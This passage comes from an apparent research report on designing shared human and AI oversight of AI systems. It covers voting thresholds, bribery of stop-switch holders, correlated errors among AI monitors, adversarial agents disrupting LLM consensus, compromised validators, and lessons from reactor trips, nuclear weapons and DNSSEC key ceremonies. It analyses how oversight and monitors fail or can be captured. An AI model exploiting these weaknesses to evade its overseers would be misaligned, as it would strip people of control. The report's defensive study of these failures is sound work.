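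Another of Dal Bó's remedies needs neither. Before the vote, the members decide by secret ballot whether to require unanimity, so the attacker also has to prevent that. If one member is enough to impose unanimity, buying the three-member committee costs $3 million. If two must agree, it costs $2 million, and if all three must, $1 million. The remedy would suit votes to restart the system, although any holder could then block a safe restart. It would be dangerous for votes to stop the system, because one bribed holder could demand unanimity and then refuse to stop it.

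The basic model favours the attacker by assuming that the attacker's promises are credible and that nobody reports them. A holder may doubt that a criminal will pay $1 million afterwards, although Dal Bó points out that someone who bribes many committees over time has a reputation to protect. The pivotal scheme also requires offers to more people than the attacker needs. If each person approached has a 20 percent chance of reporting the offer, independently of the others, the chance of exposure is 20 percent with a sole holder, 49 percent with three people and 67 percent with five, the minimum the scheme requires under a four-of-seven rule. A committee whose members have a safe way to report bribes may therefore be much harder to capture than in the $3 example. These obstacles to bribery don't stop a thief who takes the holders' keys, as has happened with shared cryptocurrency wallets.

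### Vetoes and substitutes

A corrupt holder may also ask for a bribe without waiting for an offer. In *Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993), the amount officials extract depends on how governments divide authority among them, especially on whether an applicant needs every official's approval or can choose among officials who sell the same permit.

Suppose AI developers value permission to run a system at anything from zero to $120,000, with every amount equally likely. One corrupt official who controls the permission earns most by charging a $60,000 bribe, which half the developers will pay. Suppose instead that a developer needs approval from two officials who set their prices separately. If they charge *p* and *q* thousand dollars, the first earns an amount proportional to *p*(120 − *p* − *q*), which is highest when *p* = (120 − *q*)/2. The second sets *q* the same way, so both charge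 $40,000, for a total of $80,000 that only a third of developers will pay. With three officials, the total rises to $90,000 and a quarter pay.

The total bribe rises because each official ignores how raising their own bribe reduces the others' business. If each official could grant the whole permission alone, they would undercut one another until the bribe was close to zero.

Competition between officials keeps bribes low, which helps developers of safe systems, who should not have to pay anyone. Separate vetoes raise the total bribe, which gives some protection against dangerous systems. A renewal rule that requires every holder's approval therefore makes dangerous systems harder to license corruptly, but it also exposes every developer of a safe system to extortion. The example assumes that officials don't coordinate. If veto holders secretly colluded, they would charge a lower total of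 $60,000, and more dangerous systems would get through.

A stop rule that requires only one vote creates the same opportunity for extortion, since any holder can threaten a wrongful stop and demand payment not to carry it out. When a stop must be unanimous, no holder can make that threat alone, but a developer trying to avoid a justified stop needs to bribe only one holder and can choose whoever asks for the least. Intermediate thresholds avoid both problems as long as holders act separately, because no single holder can cause or block a stop.

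### When overseers leave the work to one another

Oversight can also fail without bribery, because checking takes effort and each holder may free-ride by leaving it to the others. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a political leader who decides how many agencies should do the same job. The agencies choose their own effort and may disagree with the leader's aims. Extra agencies can help when all of them want something different from the leader, but if one already shares the leader's aims, free-riding can make several agencies less effective than one. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, showed that adding backups can make a system less reliable because of free-riding.

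A simple game shows how large the effect can be. Suppose any one of *n* holders can investigate an alarm and stop the system. Each holder loses 1 unit by investigating, or 10 units if nobody investigates. A sole holder therefore always investigates. Now suppose several holders decide separately and all investigate with the same probability. They leave the choice to chance only if both options have the same expected loss, which requires a 0.1 probability that none of the others investigates. The probability that nobody investigates is then 0.1^(*n*/(*n* − 1)), which is 1 percent for two holders, 3.2 percent for three and 7.7 percent for ten.

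In this game, adding holders leads to more missed emergencies, whereas in the binomial model adding a tenth holder makes a missed emergency ten times rarer. The results differ only because holders in the game respond to one another. The game also assumes that they cannot coordinate. A rota that names one person to investigate each alarm removes the problem, and the others can then check that person's conclusion.

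### Guards who make a site less secure

After the attacks of September 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, because every new guard might be an insider working for the attackers, guards might relax because others are on duty, and managers who feel well protected might take more risks. All three problems could apply to AI oversight. For instance, a company might release a more dangerous model because seven people have the authority to stop it.

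Sagan later gave an example of the insider problem at a Stanford panel, CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017). Officials protecting the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 had added guards in response to death threats. One of the new guards conspired with a trusted older one to work the same shift, and together they shot her.

The voting rule determines how much this argument weakens the case for more holders. If each of seven holders independently has a 2 percent chance of being an insider, the chance that at least one is an insider is 13 percent, so adding holders is risky when one can act alone. The chance that two or more are insiders is only 0.8 percent, so requiring two votes gives better protection than a sole holder does, unless insiders can recruit one another, as Gandhi's killers did.

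*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same journal by the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn, showed how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depended on Sagan's assumptions. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If only one guard needs to succeed, the force is 84 percent effective with two guards, 56 percent with five and useless with six. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The force then reaches about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it stays close to 100 percent well beyond ten guards.

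Bunn considered the multiplicative version more plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, but he stressed that nobody had published data on the real effect. He also argued that larger numbers might make each guard more effective, since guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a larger force can keep two people present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. But he added that rushed hiring can weaken background checks and that longer shifts leave guards tired. Interviews at American nuclear plants suggested that both had happened after 2001.

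Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force that grows whenever the public feels unsafe. Security improved at first, then declined because of insiders, and shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence alone did not reverse the gains, but it left the force more vulnerable to insiders. The result about insiders follows largely from the assumptions that the capacity to screen and supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, and that infiltration gets easier as supervision falls behind. These assumptions would fit a company that doubled its stop holders without vetting the new ones, but not one that expanded its vetting at the same rate.

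Bunn proposed measuring the effect of group size in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already have to undergo. AI companies could do the same by staging false alarms for groups of different sizes and timing their responses. But the guards in Bunn's tests knew when an exercise was under way, and people who know they are being tested probably shirk less than usual.

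## Experiments on groups of overseers, human and artificial

Staged alarms of the kind Bunn proposed would test shared oversight most directly, but researchers have mostly studied simpler tasks, in which groups of people, programs or AI models compute a result, answer questions, inspect images or agree on a number. None of these groups had to decide whether to shut down a working AI system. Their results are still relevant to two assumptions in the theory: that overseers make mistakes independently and that honest overseers can reach a decision together.

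### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and comparing their programs' outputs or taking a majority vote. They call this *N-version programming*. By the mid-1980s, Swedish State Railways was using two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. The method catches a mistake as long as the programs don't share it.

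*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran it on a million random ones and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

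Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. If failures at those rates had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. They failed together on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, but rounding by the computer can make the results differ.

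Voting still helped. On average, a majority vote among three of the programs failed on about 40 cases in a million, far fewer than a single program did. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million.

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of the method, disputed the result together with three former students. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA project in which six teams' programs had 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was a mistake, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested whether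 the programs failed independently. A NASA group did, using 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. One of the four critics belonged to that group.

One of the former students raised a different objection, which matters more for a shutdown vote. A majority produces a wrong answer only if most of the programs make the same error. This can protect a calculation with many possible wrong results, because programs that err may give different answers. But a vote on whether to stop a system has only one wrong answer, so overseers who err on the same case always vote the same way.

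Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures when software has to be extremely reliable. Measuring AI oversight is similarly difficult because nobody can observe enough real catastrophes or near-catastrophes to find out how often several overseers would miss the same one.

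### The same test with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 trial cases. More than half of those 48 programs then handled all one million cases correctly. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

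Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents checked the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, and nearly a third of all possible trios still failed, on about 416 cases each. Three overseers who decide by majority can likewise outvote one incompetent member, but they can't correct a misconception that two of them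 share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24 percent. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, so a company that runs five copies of one monitor with five different prompts probably gets very little extra protection.

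Failures also seemed to overlap more on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values a problem allowed. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than expected by chance was 66 percent on ordinary tests and 72 percent on these edge cases. The difference may partly reflect the larger number of edge-case tests, which makes any overlap easier to detect. If the difference is real, it is a problem for oversight, because an AI emergency is likely to be an unusual case.

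### How many independent votes a panel contains

Language models make similar mistakes outside programming too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a corresponding figure of 87 percent for legal questions.

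Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure. The results are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong models gave the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured how often models went wrong on the same test. Only the second kind of overlap matters for a yes-or-no stop vote. It is therefore unclear whether better models will make more independent overseers.

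Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

Effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when the correlation φ between them is 0, and to one judge when it is 1. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. As the number of judges *k* grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of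 the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

The answer marked correct in this test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors could be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found that disagreement among the people explained only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved.

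The next table compares majority votes with the best single model on Kohli's three sets of questions and the Colombian law test.

| Task | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
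| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

These results give only limited support for relying on the best monitor alone, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best, and different models came first on Kohli's first two sets. The tests also left out attackers, who would need to capture only one monitor in such a design. In the law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote could not always identify the right answer. A rule that stopped the system on any one model's vote would use more of these correct answers, but it would also stop the system for every model's false alarms.

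People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three language models forecasting the same 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. This is a reason to keep people among the holders, provided they don't all form their opinions from the same model's report.

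A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the system it watches. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A company that checks its AI with a closely related model may therefore miss errors that an outside model would catch. However, accidental errors on a test are only a rough guide to deliberate sabotage.

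### People who know that someone else is checking

Psychologists have looked for the shirking that Sagan warned about, which they call *social loafing*. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews experiments in which people supervised automation in a simulated chemical plant. People working in pairs each checked fewer of the automation's decisions than people working alone. In one experiment, a pair together checked no more decisions than a single person did.

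Cymek then ran two experiments on people searching images for rare targets, a task similar to reading mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting the images after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Neither partner slackened, though Cymek had expected both to. The pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms.

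In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and spent much less time searching, but found about as many targets as the first, with fewer false alarms. The pairs again found more targets than individuals did.

These two experiments do not support the prediction of the free-riding game in the economics of oversight that adding a second person increases missed emergencies. They suggest that a second overseer is worth having, and that overseers search harder if they record their own judgement of an alarm before seeing anyone else's. However, a laboratory session lasts hours, while someone watching an AI system might wait years for a real emergency, and boredom could change the result.

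### Honest agents that never finish

Even overseers who make no mistakes have to act together. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of AI agents about the simplest joint decision possible, choosing a number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, it sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, read theirs, and voted to finish or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to finish, or after 50 rounds. A *valid consensus* meant that all the honest agents held the same number and that one of them had started with it.

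The researchers first ran 600 games without adversaries, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model. Only 41.6 percent ended in a valid consensus. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 percent of games and groups of 16 in 33.3 percent. The agents usually failed by talking until the rounds ran out, and rarely by settling on a bad number.

Mentioning in the instructions that some agents might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75 to 59 percent, even though every agent was honest in both cases. People who oversee AI also need to know that a colleague may be corrupt, and the same suspicion might slow them down.

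Agreement collapsed when one real adversary joined eight honest agents. Finishing took six of the nine votes, so the adversary could not have blocked the decision by withholding its own. It succeeded by confusing the honest agents, even though it had to send everyone the same message, a restriction that a Byzantine holder in the theory does not face.

The average combines very different results from the two models. The version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) succeeded in 67 percent of games without adversaries, and the version with 8 billion succeeded in only 16 percent. Both are small by current standards, and frontier models may do much better. Berdoz and colleagues also tested only one adversarial strategy, with 25 games per setting.

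These failures would matter most for decisions that require negotiation, such as the terms of a restart, because holders can vote to stop the system without discussing it first.

### Throwing away the extreme values

Anand and Pappas gave a similar game to groups with 15 honest agents, each running a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Under the *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 bound, such a group could withstand up to seven adversaries with a suitable method. On their own, the agents often failed with far fewer. With six adversaries, they never agreed in 30 games, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

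The researchers then added a filter from classical work on distributed computing. It runs between the messages and the language model, and works as follows in each round:

1. Collect the numbers that the agents proposed in the previous round.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Delete the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, where *f* is the number of adversaries the group wants to survive.
4. Show the remaining numbers to the language model, which makes its next proposal.

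Suppose seven agents propose 1, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24 and 49, and *f* is two. The filter deletes 1, 18, 24 and 49, leaving 20, 21 and 22. It may delete honest numbers, as it does here with 18 and 24, but every number it keeps is within the range of the honest ones. If an adversary's number remains, the filter must have deleted two numbers at least as high. At most one of them can belong to the other adversary, so at least one is honest. The same reasoning applies at the low end.

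With the filter, the groups agreed in about 100 percent of games. It also worked when the researchers set *f* to six but there were only four, two or no adversaries. This is useful because a defender will rarely know the exact number. With no adversaries, the filter raised agreement from 60 to 100 percent in a set of ten games, presumably by removing stray proposals that distracted the agents.

The adversaries were easy to filter out because they did not know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the range, where it deletes numbers. A cleverer adversary could propose numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers and perhaps keep the group divided. The mathematical guarantee of agreement also assumes that agents update their numbers by a fixed formula, but a language model can ignore the numbers it receives.

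In a yes-or-no vote, the filter acts as a threshold rule. If seven holders vote and the filter deletes two votes from each end, three votes remain. At least one of these is a vote to stop if three or more holders voted to stop, and all three are if five or more did. Quorum theory gives the same limits, three and five, for a plain stop with two Byzantine holders. The filter is more useful for decisions of degree, such as how far to slow a system down or how suspicious its behaviour looks.

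Scores with several parts have no single order from lowest to highest. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) had AI evaluators rate answers on five criteria and combined the ratings with a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance from all of them. A minority of dishonest evaluators can move this point only a limited distance, because it stays close to most of the ratings.

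### Validators that always approve or always block

In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) simulated five validators that check an AI agent's work on software before it can proceed. This resembles a renewal rule, since nothing happens without approval. They varied the number of compromised validators from zero to five, and compared unanimity with rules that needed fewer approvals.

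Requiring unanimous approval gave the best protection when the compromised validators approved everything. It let through less than 1 percent of bad work with two compromised validators, 2.2 percent with three and 14.8 percent with four. Majority voting let through 2.2 percent with only two.

A single compromised validator that blocked everything stopped all good work under every voting rule, because any validator could issue a "blocker" verdict that halted the work before anyone counted the votes. The same veto explains why majority voting did so well against compromised validators that approved everything. An honest validator wrongly approved bad work 14.8 percent of the time. In a plain majority vote with two compromised validators and three honest ones, bad work would pass if even one honest validator made that mistake, which would happen about 38 percent of the time.

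The simulation also assumed that honest validators err independently. With two honest validators left, the rate of 2.2 percent is 14.8 percent multiplied by itself. If their errors had the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among AI judges, about 7 percent of bad work would get through.

Prifti and colleagues defend the veto by arguing that a wrongful block is visible and requires one human review, while a wrongful approval may go unnoticed. They also suggest letting new validators take part without the power to block until they have proved reliable. The defence is convincing for software waiting to be merged, but less so for an AI model that hospitals are using, because a wrongful stop does harm before anyone can review it. Counting independent sources of evidence instead of votes can make such stops rarer. Zanolini found that, at equal safety, counting sources blocked 0.9 percent of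 correct payments, compared with 7.4 percent for the best way of counting votes.

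## Operating records from nuclear safety, nuclear weapons and internet root keys

Nobody was harmed when a group of overseers failed in those experiments, but three other fields have relied on shared control for decades with much more at stake. Instruments in nuclear power plants vote on whether to shut down the reactor, nuclear weapons crews work in pairs, and the internet's naming system depends on a cryptographic key that takes several people to use.

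### Two votes out of four

In the most common type of power reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. In an emergency shutdown, or *trip*, circuit breakers cut the current to the magnets, the rods fall into the core, and the chain reaction stops.

Many plants have four separate sets of instruments, or *channels*, each with its own sensors and power supply. Each channel compares quantities such as pressure with fixed limits and votes for a trip when a reading passes its limit. Two votes out of four are enough to start a trip. In reactors built by the American company Combustion Engineering, this rule is built into the wiring. The four channels make six pairs, and each pair has its own relays, which start a trip when both channels vote for one.

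A channel that loses power counts as a vote to trip. In this report's terms for AI systems, this is a renewal rule, because the reactor runs only while at least three of the four channels keep sending a normal signal.

Technicians have to test the channels while the reactor is running, and a channel under test can't vote properly. They can bypass it, which leaves a rule of two out of three, or set it to vote for a trip, so one more vote trips the reactor. The table assumes, for illustration, that each channel independently misses an emergency 1 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time.

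| State of the system | Votes still needed | Missed trip | Wrongful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four channels, all working | 2 of 4 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |
| Four channels, one bypassed | 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Four channels, one set to trip | 1 of 3 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| Three channels, one bypassed | 2 of 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

When one of four channels is bypassed for testing or maintenance, a fault in another can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. A three-channel system loses half of that protection during a bypass, because a fault in either of the remaining two channels can block a trip. A council of AI overseers likewise needs spare members, so that it keeps this protection when someone is on holiday or ill.

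### Stuck breakers and manual trips

*Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) used American operating records from 1984 to 1995 to estimate how often the protection systems of Westinghouse reactors would fail to trip the reactor. A later volume of *Reliability Study* (Wierman, Beck and colleagues, 2001) covered Combustion Engineering reactors up to 1998.

Complete failures happen too rarely to calculate a rate from counts, so analysts estimate failure rates for the parts and combine them in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would prevent a trip. Engineers reviewed about 2,400 events for the Combustion Engineering study, according to Idaho National Laboratory. They discarded those that did not apply and sorted the rest into independent and common-cause failures.

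The sorting matters because shared failures greatly weaken a vote. If a tenth of each channel's missed votes in the example had a cause common to all four channels, the two-of-four rule would miss about one emergency in 1,000 instead of four in a million.

A shared fault can also lie in the equipment that acts on the vote. At the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey, the instruments correctly signaled a trip on 25 February 1983, but both trip breakers stayed closed. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. The automatic signal relied on one release device in each breaker, and both had stuck. The manual signal also powered a second device in each breaker. Investigators found that the breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

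A manual trip needs no vote, so an operator who sees something the instruments miss can act without persuading anyone. AI companies could likewise require two alarms for an automatic stop but only one person for a manual one. Salem suggests that the two routes should share as little equipment as possible, and that someone should check after every stop whether both worked.

One false reading does not trip a four-channel reactor. A spurious trip can still occur if a fault reaches two channels, or if one channel gives a false reading while technicians have another set to trip. The owner loses electricity sales, but the trip tests the breakers and rods. Analysts have used plants' trip histories to count how often components had to work. AI companies could collect similar data by stopping real systems in regular drills.

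Plants are now replacing analogue protection systems with digital ones, which can check themselves for faults. But if all four channels run the same software, they may all fail on the same input. In the experiments, many of the programs did so even though they were written separately.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. A safeguard that prevents unauthorised use may also prevent authorised use, so this *always/never* problem resembles the trade-off between missed and wrongful stops.

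The two aims conflicted when the United States stationed weapons with its NATO allies. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never* reports that the Kennedy administration wanted greater assurance that nobody could use them without presidential consent. Sandia developed the *permissive action link*, a coded lock intended to stop anyone unauthorised from using a weapon in their possession. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

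Several safeguards may also provide less protection than they seem to. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and both bombs fell out. Some of the safety devices in such bombs relied on physical signs of a deliberate drop, which an accidental drop can also produce. One bomb went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a switch still set to "safe" prevented a nuclear explosion.

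The *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to carry out every step in using a nuclear weapon. According to the website PolicyRisk, it applies to missile, submarine and bomber crews, and neither person can complete the task alone. But the order comes from one person, the president, who may consult advisers but does not need their agreement. The crews check that an order is genuine, while the president decides whether it is wise.

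Two-person launch crews protect against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. Similarly, spreading shutdown switches over forty data centres doesn't protect against a corrupt minister when the staff at every centre follow that minister's orders.

Insiders have also evaded the controls on weapons because they feared the weapons would be unavailable when needed. On 27 June 1950, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, Curtis LeMay, who headed Strategic Air Command, made a secret agreement with the general in charge of the base that stored its bombs. LeMay's command would take the bombs if a nuclear attack cut communications. Both men presumably believed they were serving their country. Engineers with equally good intentions might make similar private arrangements if they expect an AI oversight council to be too slow.

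A missile launch differs from an AI shutdown mainly in what happens if no one acts. The missile stays where it is, so requiring two people to agree on a launch makes the worst outcome less likely. An AI system keeps running, and a two-person rule for stopping it would let either person block the stop. The rule is therefore better suited to restarting a dangerous system or releasing a copy of it.

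Locks would also protect AI systems less than they protect weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) sets the goal of preventing or delaying unauthorised use. Delay is valuable for a stolen bomb because soldiers may recover it before the thief defeats the lock, but a thief who has stolen an AI model can make more copies before anyone responds.

The military also tries to measure how reliably crews carry out orders. According to the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), one measure is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon. Exercises can provide evidence about this probability, but they provide much less about how often two crew members would conspire to use a weapon without an order.

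### The key ceremony

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of machines. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, let software check that nobody has altered the answers. The checks follow a chain of signatures that begins with a single root key.

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps this key at facilities in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. About four times a year, PTI holds a *key ceremony*, in which participants use the root key to approve the working keys for a later three-month period. The company Verisign uses those working keys to sign the list of top-level domains, such as .com.

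The root key is stored in tamper-resistant devices. Under PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating a device requires three of seven *crypto officers*, who must come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign. Each facility has its own seven officers. An officer's smart card stays in a deposit box inside a safe at the facility, and the officer takes home only the key to the box. The cards' PIN adds little security, since the policy sets it to 11223344 for every card. Another seven outsiders hold shares of a recovery key, and restoring the root key from an encrypted backup requires five of those shares.

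Using the root key takes at least seven people in four kinds of role, including those who open the room and the safes. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of finding enough colluding people below one in a million, assuming 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest.

The binomial formula supports this if each person independently has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is then about 0.4 percent. The group also needs the administrator, the witness and one person from each of the two pairs who can open the safes, which lowers the overall chance to about one in 11 million. But these four work for PTI or ICANN. If an attacker captured their employer, the attacker would need only three dishonest officers, and the chance would rise to about one in 270.

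IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 officers and share-holders from 17 countries. Four have served since 2010, although PTI, which runs IANA for ICANN, says that terms are limited. Tirole argues that long relationships help people collude, which would favour replacing the representatives more often.

The ceremony also has to be repeated regularly, because each signature by the root key lasts at most 21 days and PTI normally produces three months' worth at a time. Without new signatures, networks that check them might stop finding websites, as the news site Domain Incite explained in 2020. People cannot renew an AI system's permission every minute, but they could meet four times a year and sign a batch of permissions for machines to release. This would keep a system from running indefinitely without approval, but it would be little use in an emergency, because the signers could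 not easily withdraw permissions that the machines already had.

### The jammed safe

PTI scheduled its fortieth ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, workers were replacing the locks on the two safes needed for the ceremony, one holding the signing devices and the other the deposit boxes. The first replacement went well. On the second safe, the old lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move.

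In *Root KSK Management in 2020*, PTI's president, Davies (2020), recalled wondering whether somebody had misdialled the safe's combination, which had happened before. PTI could have moved the ceremony to Culpeper, but that facility had a different group of crypto officers. PTI decided to have a locksmith drill into the safe.

The officers had come from around the world and usually stayed for only two days. At least three had to remain, and one who did wrote APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). PTI had expected the drilling to take a few hours, but it took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it triggered the lock's defences against burglars. *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) announced a new start time 75 hours after the original one, and the ceremony went ahead that evening.

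This was a coordination failure with no attacker. The three-of-seven rule allowed for four absent officers, but not for the failure of a safe that all seven depended on.

The delay did no harm because the ceremony was preparing signatures for April to June, which left spare time that an emergency stop would not have. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) could therefore state that service would continue without interruption.

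### When the officers could not travel

The pandemic caused a larger problem two months later because few of the officers could reach the facility. PTI had spread them around the world to make collusion harder. Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a threat.

For the ceremony of 23 April, four officers sent their credentials to four stand-ins in Los Angeles. Only PTI and ICANN staff were in the room, while the officers watched by video and could object. The participants signed nine months of material, which PTI released three months at a time. The arrangement met the required number of credentials but gave PTI and ICANN staff physical control of all of them. The officers had consented, and the public broadcast would have made secret misuse difficult.

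PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes, on film, when officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. The quorum therefore does not always stop staff from using the key without the officers. According to Davies, PTI designed its security mainly to prevent *undetected* access, because it can replace a key if it knows an intruder has reached it.

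Replacing the key takes time because software worldwide must be updated to trust the new one. In an emergency, PTI aims to publish a temporary key within 48 hours. In the latest planned change, the new key appeared in January 2025, and the switch to it took place on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN said the switch had gone to plan but that it was assessing reports of affected systems.

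A visible override of this kind would suit an AI system that is probably safe and has lost its permission only because the holders cannot meet. It would be a poor safeguard against restarting a dangerous system, which might do serious damage before anyone reviewed the footage.

Both facilities are in the United States, so a single government could close them. Davies noted in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that sites elsewhere might make ceremonies easier to hold, but would also give attackers more places to break into. With more sites in rotation, each would also go unused for longer, giving an intruder more time to work unnoticed.

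### How far the records apply to AI

IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. This is good evidence that PTI follows its procedures, but weaker evidence about collusion. PTI had held 41 ceremonies by the end of April 2020, with no known misuse of the key. Even if every misuse would have been discovered, 41 ceremonies without misuse are consistent with a risk of up to 7 percent per ceremony, at 95 percent confidence. The one-in-a-million figure comes from PTI's assumption about dishonesty, and the record is too short to establish a risk that low.

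Reactors provide much more data, because parts fail fairly often and the technology changes slowly. AI developers may replace a model and its monitors within months, so last year's failure rates may not apply. Reactor data also come almost entirely from accidents and wear. Deliberate attacks on industrial safety systems, such as the TRITON malware, are rare, and opponents don't normally try to deceive pressure sensors.

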